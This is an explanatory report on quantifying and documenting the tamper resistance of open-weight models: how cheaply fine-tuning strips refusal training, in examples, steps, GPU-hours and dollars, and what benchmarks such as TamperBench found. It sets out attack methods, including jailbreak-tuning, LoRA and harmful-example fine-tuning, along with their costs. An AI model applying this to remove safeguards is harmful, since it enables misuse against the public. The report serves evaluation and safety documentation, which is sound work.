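# Measuring and reporting how easily refusals can be removed from open-weight AI models

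## Refusals, open weights and what a number would describe

The tamper resistance of an AI model is how well its safeguards hold when someone alters the model itself. It matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. Developers commonly train these models to decline harmful requests, but people who have the weights can undo that training, often easily. Researchers have tried to measure how easily by counting the fine-tuning examples, hours of computing or dollars an attack requires, or by scoring how harmful the model's answers become afterwards. Developers could include a reliable figure in the documentation they publish with a model, much as safes are rated by how many minutes they withstand a burglar's tools.

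### Open weights

A language model's weights, also called its parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. They determine what the model writes in response to a given text. OpenAI released two models in August 2025. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory.

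A closed model stays on its developer's servers, so the developer can screen what customers send and receive, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how, once the weights are public, users can switch off any filter that runs alongside the model, and no one monitors use centrally. Release is also permanent. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

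The only safeguards left are those the developer trained into the weights. They matter more as models become more capable, and the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

### How a model learns to refuse

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words and picks up facts and skills, including hazardous ones. Later training shapes how it responds to people. To teach refusal, a developer may show the model harmful requests paired with the desired responses, or reward the answers that human raters prefer. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes the first approach as learning a mapping from each prompt to a target response, which determines whether and how the model answers. Many of those target responses open with the same stock refusal, and the model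 can learn to link that phrase to alarming words in the prompt more than to the intent behind them. It then also refuses harmless questions that contain such words. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

None of this removes what a model learned in pretraining. Jain and colleagues (2023, quoted in O'Brien, Casper and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*, 2025) found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them. When the wrapper hides an ability, a little further training on a related task brings it back. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports the same view of safety training specifically.

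A refusal can make a model look less able than it is. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of written biology questions because it declined to answer. That score describes the model's behaviour and can't be used to judge what its weights contain.

### Kinds of tampering

Tampering means changing a model's weights or its internal activations so that its safeguards weaken. The usual method is fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on new examples. Researchers call it adversarial fine-tuning when the aim is to remove safeguards or add harmful abilities. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a variant that needs less computation because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. Someone can also change the activations, the intermediate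 numbers a model computes while it processes text, to steer it away from refusing without retraining it. Casper and colleagues list several other kinds of modification that can weaken safeguards, and note that research on tamper resistance has concentrated on fine-tuning.

Developers can erode a model's refusals unintentionally while adapting it for some ordinary purpose. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for tamper resistance, distinguishes this accidental tampering from malicious tampering. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) starts from the observation that a model fine-tuned for a specialist field often refuses far fewer harmful prompts than the model it came from.

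Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and fine-tuning, so the most a defence can do is make the work onerous. Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of degree, which is the main reason to measure it with a number.

### Refusing, and never having learned

Developers can train a model to refuse requests it could otherwise answer. They can also remove hazardous material from the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering of this sort. Many models have both safeguards. For example, OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the data for gpt-oss and then trained the model to refuse.

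Refusal and ignorance respond very differently to attack. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data with text related to biological threats removed. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning (a step is one update of the weights) on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of text on the missing subject. In earlier work, safeguards added after pretraining failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The difference probably arises because an attacker can remove a refusal just by changing how the model behaves, but has to supply any knowledge the model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to become the bottleneck, and note that the research dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

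Filtering harmful information out of training data also has weaknesses. The filtered models answered well once the relevant passage was in the prompt, as it would be if the model had a search tool. Filtering also depends on labelling enormous quantities of text correctly, which *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls a critical challenge. It can also fail to show any effect. Wallace and colleagues found no sign that gpt-oss was weaker in biology than o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained on roughly twice as much biology-related data. The theory behind filtering is disputed too. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the absence of harmful information at release cannot by itself guarantee slow recovery, and shows that the measured advantage of O'Brien's filtered models could disappear under a different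 attack.

The more important limit for refusals is that filtering may not make them harder to remove. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but fails for propensities such as willingness to go along with a harmful request. They tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. So a developer probably cannot make refusals durable by filtering training data, and an impressive figure for missing biology knowledge is no evidence of how long the same model would keep refusing to help with fraud, for example. Anyone who publishes a number therefore has to say which safeguard it describes.

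### Model cards and their readers

The natural place for such a number is the model card, the document published with a model that describes its training, tests, limits and risks. Developers of closed products often publish a "system card" instead, which also covers the filters and monitoring around the model. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a model card because other people would build the surrounding systems and decide how to keep them safe.

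Developers are the first to use a tamper-resistance figure, before the model card exists. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI criticise the common practice of estimating the harm of an open release from how often the model refuses unsafe prompts. They argue that this covers only the released version, while a determined attacker would use an altered one. They tested altered versions of gpt-oss before its release, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

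OpenAI warns in the card that businesses may need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products. A company that adapts the model, such as a hospital or bank that fine-tunes it on its own records, would like to know how much of the refusal training will survive. A worst-case figure for deliberate attack is only indirect evidence of this, so a score measured after harmless fine-tuning would be more useful.

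Regulators' interest in the figure comes from developers' legal duties. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must judge whether a model's risks are acceptable before deploying it, and adversarial testing is one of the methods for analysing those risks. The legal-news site Mondaq explains that these safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that the Code's examples of mitigations include fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests. If a developer reports using this mitigation on a downloadable model, an official has good reason to ask how much effort would undo it.

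Finally, outside evaluators need to know which attacks the developer tried, how hard it tried them and how it measured harm. Without these details, they can't repeat the test, and the figure is of little use to them.

### Two forms of figure

A published number for a single model can measure either how much effort an attacker needs to reach a given level of harmfulness or how harmful the altered model is after a given amount of effort.

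The first form, effort to threshold, is the least effort found that brings a model to a stated harm score while keeping most of its general ability. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) gives a harmless example. Bringing a one-billion-parameter model with suppressed medical knowledge up to the level of an ordinary one took 2.09 million tokens of medical text, compared with 0.10 million for a model protected by filtering alone. The threshold was for skill at predicting medical text, not for removing refusals, but the effort needed to remove refusals can be reported in the same way.

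The other form is a harm score at a fixed budget. Hossain and colleagues allowed 40 trials for each attack on each of 21 models. On every model, the most damaging attack produced a score above 0.74 on StrongREJECT, which grades answers to harmful prompts from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and convincingness.

Both forms need a utility limit, the largest loss of general ability allowed before an attack counts as failed. Hossain and colleagues set theirs at a tenth of the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without a limit, some of the altered models scored as very harmful but had lost much of the competence that would make their answers useful.

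Two models can look far apart or nearly equal depending on whether a report gives the amount of fine-tuning needed to reach a threshold or the score at the end of an attack. Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model needed about nine times as much fine-tuning as a model protected by finer-grained filtering to reach the threshold for medical text, but the two scored about the same on medical questions by the end of a longer attack.

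Both forms also err in the same direction, because each depends on the best attack the testers found. If they missed a better one, the reported cost is too high or the harm score too low, and either error makes the model look more resistant to attack than it is. O'Brien and colleagues say their own tests give only a lower bound on the worst case. Rosati and colleagues define recovery time only for a stated attack and a stated threshold. A guarantee that covers a whole family of attacks has to hold for the fastest of them.

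Whether a figure of either form belongs in a model card depends on whether readers can compare it between models and whether it stays true as attacks improve.

Published results are hard to compare. Casper and colleagues note that researchers variously count tokens, steps, computing and effort, and Hossain and colleagues found that papers proposing defences differ in their attacks, their assumptions about the attacker and their measures of success. Casper and colleagues also observe that the inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while the best result confirmed by other researchers is around several hundred steps. (One step usually covers several examples, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.) The weights of a released model never change, and its developer cannot patch the copies already in circulation. Attacks keep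 improving, so the least effort known to remove a given model's refusals, measured in the same units, can stay the same or fall but cannot rise.

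## Counting examples, GPU-hours and dollars

Researchers first measured the cost of removing refusals by attacking one model at a time, and papers from 2026 still quote two results from 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples for less than $0.20, after which it complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

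The two sums paid for different things, so they don't show that Meta's model was about a thousand times harder to strip of its refusals than OpenAI's. The twenty cents was what OpenAI charged to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, on its own servers. OpenAI could have changed that price or refused the job. The $200 is a limit on the computing bill for Meta's model, whose weights the researchers held themselves.

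Qi and colleagues also attacked an open-weight model, Llama-2, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, but their twenty-cent figure applies only to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The figure still appears in arguments about open weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* asserts that removing safeguards is far cheaper when the weights are public. That may well be true, but comparing the two famous numbers would suggest the opposite.

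Other early results used different units. Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred examples, according to the same paper. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in 2025 that a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes were enough, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. These figures don't show whether refusals became harder to remove between 2023 and 2025.

### Defining cost to threshold

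A definition helps to show what is missing. Suppose a developer releases a model *M*. An attack *a* turns it into an altered model *a*(*M*) and costs *c*(*a*) in some stated unit. Let *H* be a score for how harmful a model's answers are and *G* a score for its general ability. The cost to threshold is then

*C*(*h*, *u*) = the minimum of *c*(*a*) over all attacks for which *H*(*a*(*M*)) ≥ *h* and *G*(*a*(*M*)) ≥ (1 − *u*) × *G*(*M*).

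Here *h* is the harm threshold and *u* is the utility limit, written as a fraction of the model's original ability. Anyone publishing a figure has to choose *h*, *u*, both scores, and whether to count examples, GPU-hours or dollars, and each choice can change the figure.

The choice of harm threshold can determine whether a run shows how much training an attack needs. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several open-weight models on harmful examples and scored them at 21 points during training, which gave a curve of harm against training. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no added defence, finished at 0.528 on StrongREJECT in the most aggressive of three runs. The curve for that run shows how much training it took to reach a threshold of 0.5, but it gives no figure for a threshold of 0.7, because the finished model fell short of it. Every model in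 Hossain and colleagues' tests passed 0.7, though those tests used other attacks and prompts.

The wording of the utility limit matters just as much. In one of Zloczower and colleagues' runs, the harm score of a defended version of the Zephyr model rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while its accuracy on general questions fell from 0.574 to 0.501. The accuracy loss was 7.3 percentage points, or 12.7% of the original score. An evaluator would therefore record a successful attack if the limit were a loss of ten percentage points, but a failed one if it were a tenth of the original score.

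Averaging the harm score across categories also hides variation. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a study of prompt-based attacks, which leave the weights unchanged, found that the compute an attacker needed varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm within a single model. The spread may differ for fine-tuning, but if it is similar, one average score would hide which category's refusals fail first.

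The cost of an attack also depends on luck, because fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. The same attack can pass the threshold on one run and miss it on the next. If it works one time in four, an attacker should expect to pay for about four runs. In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), an early attempt to make harmful uses of a model more expensive, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues repeated the whole simulated attack six times with different random seeds and samples of data, which gave them a range across simulated attackers. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each of their attacks only once, so a cost read from one of their curves comes without such a range.

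*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a very similar definition for the effort a defender needs to make a model robust. It counts the compute the defender uses until attacks succeed no more than 10% of the time, provided that the model's ordinary accuracy stays within two points of its starting value. Two details would be worth copying when measuring attacks. The model has to meet the target again at the next checkpoint, so that a single unusual result does not count. The total also includes the compute used to search for adversarial examples as well as to train with them.

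### Why a published cost is an upper bound

The minimum in the definition runs over every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of. Testers can only try a finite set and report the cheapest success within it. The minimum over part of a set is never smaller than the minimum over the whole, so

true cost to threshold ≤ cheapest success among the attacks tried.

A published figure is therefore an upper bound, so later attacks can only lower it, though a correction can raise it if, for instance, someone rescores the altered model and finds that it never reached the threshold.

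A failed attack gives much less information than a successful one, which sets an upper bound on the effort needed to remove refusals. If a tester runs ten attacks for 10,000 steps each and none reaches the threshold, reporting "more than 10,000 steps" in the model card would be accurate for those ten attacks, but an eleventh might succeed in fifty steps. Only a proof that covers all attacks of some kind could set a lower bound, however many attacks fail.

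*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* treats runs that missed their target as censored, the statistical term for observations where measurement stopped before the event occurred. In one set of 16 runs, the defender always reached the target, so the amount needed to reach it could be measured every time. Under another training recipe, the defender never reached the target, and attacks still succeeded 15 to 35% of the time at best. The paper concludes that its result "belongs to a method as well as to a risk". Similarly, a finding that a model withstood attacks depends on which attacks were tried.

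Even for one attack on one model, the first checkpoint on the curve that passes the threshold gives only an upper bound on the least training required. Zloczower and colleagues warn against treating it as the minimum in their own data. Their training runs started slowly and sped up over the first few hundred steps, on a schedule designed for 3,375 steps. An attacker who planned a short run from the start could pass the threshold sooner.

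### What each unit leaves out

A count of examples measures how much data the attacker has to find or write, but not how long the examples are or how often the model is trained on each one. Zloczower and colleagues used 9,000 distinct examples three times each, in batches of eight, which makes 27,000 presentations and 3,375 steps. Reporting only the number of distinct examples would make this attack look a third as long as reporting the number of presentations would.

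The number of examples also doesn't measure what the data cost. This hardly matters for removing refusals, since one person could write ten or even a hundred examples in a few days. It matters more for teaching a model knowledge it never acquired, as the price of O'Brien and colleagues' biology dataset suggests. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much, if at all, the need for training data can hold attackers back. The answer probably depends on whether the attacker has to remove refusals or add missing knowledge.

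Most claims about defences are stated in training steps, but steps vary in size. One step can use a single example or several hundred. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack averaged about 30,000 tokens a step, while a step with eight sequences of 2,048 tokens, a plausible size for a small operation, contains about 16,400. Ten thousand steps can therefore mean nearly twice as much training in one paper as in another.

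The amount of computing in each training step also depends on the training method. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper proposing a defence, used 500 steps for attacks that imitate written answers and 100 for attacks by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for some of them. Although the imitation attacks used five times as many steps, all of the attacks took between 1.00 and 1.83 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). A reinforcement-learning step must therefore have used about three to nine times as much computing as an imitation step, so comparing the attacks by steps alone understates the computing that reinforcement learning needs.

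Counting tokens accounts for differences in batch size and example length, but papers can count different tokens. For its curves, *A Few Steps Further* counts the tokens in the answers on which the model trained, including repeats, but not the tokens in the prompts, which also take computation to process. Processing a token also takes far more computation in a large model than in a small one.

Multiplying the tokens by the size of the model gives the number of arithmetic operations. *Risk Under Pressure* argues for using operations as the common unit, because evaluations with a fixed number of queries hide very large differences in how much computing attacks use. Some models that looked robust when measured by queries failed badly when measured by computing. The argument extends fairly easily to fine-tuning, and counting operations has the added advantage that the count does not depend on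 the date or the hardware.

Counting examples instead of operations can reverse a ranking of models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* found that the number of examples a defender needed fell with model size, in proportion to *N* to the power −0.42, where *N* is the number of weights. A model ten times larger would need about 38% as many examples, but each would take roughly ten times as much computing to process, so the total computing would rise almost fourfold. This result comes from defending models that sort spam from ordinary mail, and it may not hold for attacks on refusals. If those attacks follow a similar pattern, larger models would appear easier to attack when measured in examples and harder when measured in operations.

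The work done in a GPU-hour depends on the hardware and the user, since a new processor does more in an hour than an old one and an expert gets more out of either. GPU-hours also don't show whether someone can get the hardware they need. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes before training begins, so it does not fit on a single 80-gigabyte processor. Someone who needs five GPU-hours for such a model usually has to rent several processors at once, or use a method that compresses the model, instead of simply renting one processor for five hours.

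Dollars are the easiest unit for an outsider to understand, but they go out of date the fastest. Rental prices for the same amount of computing differ between providers and tend to fall over time, so the dollar cost of an attack can halve in two years without anyone improving the attack. A reader who has only the dollar figures cannot tell whether a lower cost reflects cheaper hardware or a weaker safeguard.

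### From steps to dollars

Readers can convert between the units by multiplication if the paper reports enough information. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) uses the standard approximation that training takes about six operations per weight per token. For a model with *N* weights trained on *D* tokens, the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, takes about 2*ND* operations, and the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights, takes about 4*ND*.

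A run of 1,000 steps on a model with 70 billion weights, with eight sequences of 2,048 tokens in each step, uses 1,000 × 8 × 2,048, or about 16.4 million, tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, the run needs about 6.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor, can sustain around 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second when training runs well, which is some 40% of its rated speed. The run then takes about 17,200 seconds, or just under 5 GPU-hours. *AgentFloor* (2026), a study of small open-weight models, priced a rented H100 at $2.50 an hour. At that price, the run costs about $12.

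The table repeats the calculation for a run ten times as long and for an attacker who runs each attack 40 times to find good training settings.

| Attack on a 70-billion-weight model | Tokens | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps, one run | 16.4 million | 6.9 × 10¹⁸ | 4.8 | $12 |
| 10,000 steps, one run | 164 million | 6.9 × 10¹⁹ | 48 | $120 |
| 1,000 steps, 40 runs | 655 million | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 191 | $480 |
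| 10,000 steps, 40 runs | 6.6 billion | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 1,911 | $4,800 |

These numbers are rough. If the attacker's hardware runs at half the assumed speed, every cost doubles. Low-rank adaptation saves about a third of the operations because it doesn't compute adjustments for the original weights. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5 billion, so it needs far fewer operations per token than the 70-billion-weight model in the table, which uses all of its weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, all the costs in the table fall by a factor of ten.

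A measured run suggests that the method is about right. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026), one step in building a defence was fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model on 2,500 harmful examples. This took 62 seconds on four H200 processors, or a little over four minutes of GPU time. The approximation gives nine minutes if every example filled 2,048 tokens, and shorter examples would easily explain the difference. At $2.50 an hour, the run would have cost about 17 cents, though an H200 is newer than an H100 and may well cost more to rent.

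Casper and colleagues made a similar estimate when they questioned whether tamper resistance could ever be a meaningful barrier. They noted that even if a model withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning, an attacker may be able to run those steps in minutes for tens of dollars. The longest attack in O'Brien and colleagues' study of filtered models, which Casper and colleagues cite, fine-tuned a model with 6.9 billion weights on about 300 million tokens. Priced in the same way, that attack takes 8.6 GPU-hours and costs $22. This agrees with their cost estimate, but finishing in minutes would require plenty of hardware, since sixteen GPUs would need about half an hour and a single GPU would need 8.6 hours. For a model ten times the size, the same attack would still cost only a little over $200.

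A defence that raises the number of steps from 1,000 to 10,000 adds $108 to the attacker's bill in the table, though it would be a large improvement in a research paper. Carlini and colleagues made a similar point about attacks on other kinds of model in a 2019 passage that Zloczower and colleagues cite, writing that there are few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. On small models, even a large ratio can amount to very little money. At one billion weights, the twentyfold gap between Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed and filtered models is the difference between roughly two cents and a tenth of a cent.

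Any refusal safeguard can also add only a limited amount to an attacker's costs if the developer has published the base model, the version from before it learned to follow instructions or refuse. An attacker can teach the base model to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse. *Token Buncher* puts this at 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours for standard open models, some 270 to 1,400 times as much as its own attacks on finished models. At $2.50 an hour, that is $1,250 to $6,400, which is about the most that even a perfect refusal safeguard on such a model could make an attacker pay. The safeguard could be worth more when the developer keeps the base model private.

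### What the computing bill does not cover

The table's last two rows differ in whether they include the cost of failed runs. An attack rarely works best on the first try, so testers repeat it to find good settings, as Hossain and colleagues did in their 40 trials. A paper can report the cost of the best run alone, which is the cost of repeating the attack, or the total for all runs, which is the cost of discovering it. The two differ by a factor of 40 in the table, and both are legitimate measures of what it costs to remove a model's refusals.

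How much an attacker would have to spend depends on what the attacker already knows. Someone working on an unfamiliar model with a new defence may have to search for a method that works, unless they have read the paper that broke that defence. Experience alone can change the cost considerably. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about $4,400 removing the refusals of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, and estimated that a team that had done such a thing before would spend $1,200.

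An attacker could also search for settings on a smaller model. Forty runs of 1,000 steps on a 7-billion-weight model from the same family would cost about $48, and one final run on the 70-billion-weight model would cost another $12. If the settings carry over, the total is $60, instead of $480 for searching on the larger model. *Risk Under Pressure* found that attackers who use prompts can save this way, by developing an attack on a substitute model and then using it on a larger target. The method may not work as well for fine-tuning, but a tester looking for the lowest attack cost ought to try it.

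Searching for good attack settings can use resources that a measure of computing leaves out. *Self-Destructing Models* limited the amount of data its simulated adversary could train on and gave it 50 trials to find good settings. But the adversary could compare those settings on the full evaluation set, which contained much more data than it was supposed to have. The authors acknowledge that this strongly favours the adversary. That is sensible for a worst-case test, but it means the number of training examples understates the data used in the attack.

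Nearly all of these figures exclude skill and wages. A week of a competent engineer's time costs more than any single run in the table. Developers would probably struggle to measure labor consistently, since the hours depend on who does the work and what software is available. A model card could at least state how many people worked on the test and for how long.

Once someone posts a copy of a model with its refusals removed, everyone else can download it instead of repeating the work. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The cost to threshold describes how hard it is to produce the first such copy, so for a popular model it is a poor guide to what the average misuser will spend.

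### Why the published figures do not fit in one table

Some of the differences between published costs can be removed by arithmetic. Anyone who knows the number of weights, the tokens per step and the number of steps can convert a result into operations, and then into dollars at today's prices. The early figures lack the detail needed to do this. Lermen and colleagues' $200 is only an upper limit on what they spent, at 2023 prices. At $2.50 an hour, it would buy 80 GPU-hours, in which an H100 could train a 70-billion-weight model on about 270 million tokens, but their actual computation may have been quite different. Qi and colleagues' twenty cents can't be converted at all, because it was the fee OpenAI charged them as customers, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

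Attacks that cost about the same in dollars can also differ greatly in how many examples they use. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo used ten examples and the one on the 7-billion-weight model used 2,500, but each cost under twenty cents. A table that reported only the dollar cost would hide this difference.

The thresholds are harder to reconcile than the units. No formula converts a description like "responsive to nearly any harmful instruction" into a measurement like a StrongREJECT score of 0.5. Comparing them requires scoring the altered models again with the same test, using either the models themselves or their saved answers. The utility limit is also hard to apply across papers. If a paper did not measure how the attack affected general ability, a reader cannot tell whether its least resource-intensive successful attack stayed within the limit.

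Converting results to the same unit does not make them comparable if they came from different attacks. Suppose one team breaks model A for $12 with one attack, and another team breaks model B for $120 with a different one. Each figure is only an upper bound on the cost of breaking that model, and the first attack might have broken B for $5. The tenfold gap could reflect sturdier refusals in B, a less capable team, or an older attack, so the two figures do not show which model is more resistant. Finding out requires running the same attacks on both models, with the same amount of searching and the same scoring method.

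## Benchmarks that attack many models in the same way

TamperBench (Hossain et al., 2026) measures how harmful a model's answers become after each of nine kinds of tampering. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) tracks a model through 500 steps of adversarial fine-tuning and summarizes the whole run in one number.

Both take up an argument from *Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities*, a 2025 paper by Che, Casper and colleagues. Their argument is that prompt-based tests can't fully assess an open-weight model, because any harm they uncover is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. The same group ran 11 attacks on versions of a Llama model that had been trained with various methods to forget hazardous biology. According to Hugging Face's *LLM GAT*, a page that presents the results, every version answered at least 36% of the hazardous-biology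 questions correctly after the most effective attack, compared with 25% for guessing.

### How TamperBench scores a model

TamperBench applies nine attacks to 21 models, which have between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights. Some of the models have an added defence. Six of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples, and two fine-tune it on harmless text. The ninth changes the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

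For each fine-tuning attack on each model, the testers run 40 trials with different training settings. Every trial produces an altered model, which they score for harm on StrongREJECT and for general ability on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They discard any trial in which the MMLU-Pro score fell by more than a tenth of its original value, and keep the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest. For an attack *a* on a model *M*, the result is

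*s*(*M*, *a*) = the highest *H* among the trials for which *G* ≥ 0.9 × *G*(*M*),

where *H* is the StrongREJECT score and *G* the MMLU-Pro score. Eight attacks with 40 trials each on 21 models come to 6,720 runs. The attack on internal representations got no such search, because a single run costs several times as much as a fine-tuning run.

Two numbers then summarise each model. The worst-case score is the largest *s* across all the attacks, and the malicious average is the mean of *s* across the attacks that intend harm. They can differ widely. If a defence limits six of seven malicious attacks to 0.10 but the seventh reaches 0.90, the worst-case score is 0.90 and the average is only 0.21. Hossain and colleagues treat the average as a sign of how much searching an attacker might need before finding something that works. The average therefore measures protection against people who don't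 yet know the successful attack, and it is much less informative once someone publishes that attack.

The search can also make a model look more resistant to attack than it is, because it picks settings to maximise harm and applies the utility limit only afterwards. Many of the 40 trials may therefore go to settings that damage the model too much to pass the limit, leaving few valid ones to choose from. A search that applied the limit from the start might well find a more harmful model that still passed.

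### Results for the 21 models

Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. Among the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90 and the malicious averages from 0.82 to 0.85. These models come from developers with different approaches to safety training, yet they scored almost the same after a thorough attack.

A form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to become more susceptible to manipulative prompts, was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models. It averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for plain fine-tuning on harmful examples and 0.81 for the low-rank form of plain fine-tuning. A developer who ran only the plain attack, with the same amount of searching, would therefore have come within a few hundredths of the stronger attack's average. For undefended models, the number of attacks tested probably matters less than how much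 effort testers put into each one.

Hossain and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on two larger models, with 30 trials and fewer attacks. After low-rank fine-tuning on harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-weight relatives. After jailbreak-tuning, the two Qwen models scored 0.88 and 0.89. These results don't suggest that refusals are harder to remove from larger models, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

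Harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusals, though to a lesser degree. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 on StrongREJECT after the two attacks that used only ordinary text. This figure would be useful to a hospital or bank adapting the model, but the testers kept the most harmful of 40 trials each time. A company that fine-tunes a model once, with settings chosen for its own task, would probably see a smaller change.

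A high score after an attack doesn't always mean that the attack achieved much. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90, among the highest results in the benchmark, but it had scored 0.64 before the attack. The attack added 0.26 to the score of a model that, as its developer released it, already complied with many harmful requests. A reader who sees only the final score would overestimate the attack's effect.

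StrongREJECT scores both a model's willingness to answer and the quality of its answers, so if two models refuse equally often, the one that writes better answers scores as more harmful. In the Llama 3 family, the versions trained to follow instructions ended up more harmful than the base versions, most clearly at one billion weights. Refusal rates were similar, so the difference apparently arose because the instruction-trained models wrote better answers. The Qwen3 family showed the opposite pattern. The finished Qwen3-4B had a malicious average of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its base version, partly because the finished model refused more often after the attack and partly because its harmful answers were worse. Someone who wants to know how well refusals survive would need the refusal component on its own.

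### The utility limit in practice

The limit excludes the full fine-tuning attack that produced the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B. The original model answered 59% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, and the benchmark requires the altered model to stay above about 53%. After this attack, the model answered 18% correctly.

Harm scores rose further when Hossain and colleagues relaxed the limit from a tenth to a fifth, with the largest jumps for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. No single limit fits every kind of misuse, because some attackers would accept a larger loss of capability. For example, a criminal who wants persuasive fraud emails can probably tolerate a model that has become worse at physics.

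MMLU-Pro is also only a stand-in for usefulness. The testers compared it with other tests of ability across 48 combinations of model and attack. In the 28 where MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least a tenth, scores for coding, conversation, mathematics and following instructions usually fell by a similar proportion. Results on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, showed no relation to MMLU-Pro scores. The limit could therefore exclude an altered model that was still good at biology research tasks, or accept one that had lost that ability.

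Because the limit is relative to each model's own starting score, it does not count any ability that a model lost to its defence. TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, is a defence that trains a model against simulated attacks. Before any attack, the published TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 0.45. A limit of one tenth therefore allows an attack to lower the TAR model's score by less than two percentage points.

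Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, left Llama models with MMLU-Pro scores of 0.07 to 0.09. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so these scores are no better than guessing, and a limit on further losses has no practical meaning. Attacks on these models still averaged at least 0.70 on StrongREJECT. The methods may not have caused this damage in their inventors' own setups. When the testers trained a model on CTRL's data mixture without its way of selecting and rewriting examples, the ability score collapsed in the same way. They suggest CTRL's training settings or data may need adjusting.

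### One defended model with two true scores

Hossain and colleagues applied seven published defences to three models each, producing 21 defended models in addition to those in the main comparison. No defence withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. On both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the malicious averages for Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD were within 0.04 of the undefended model's.

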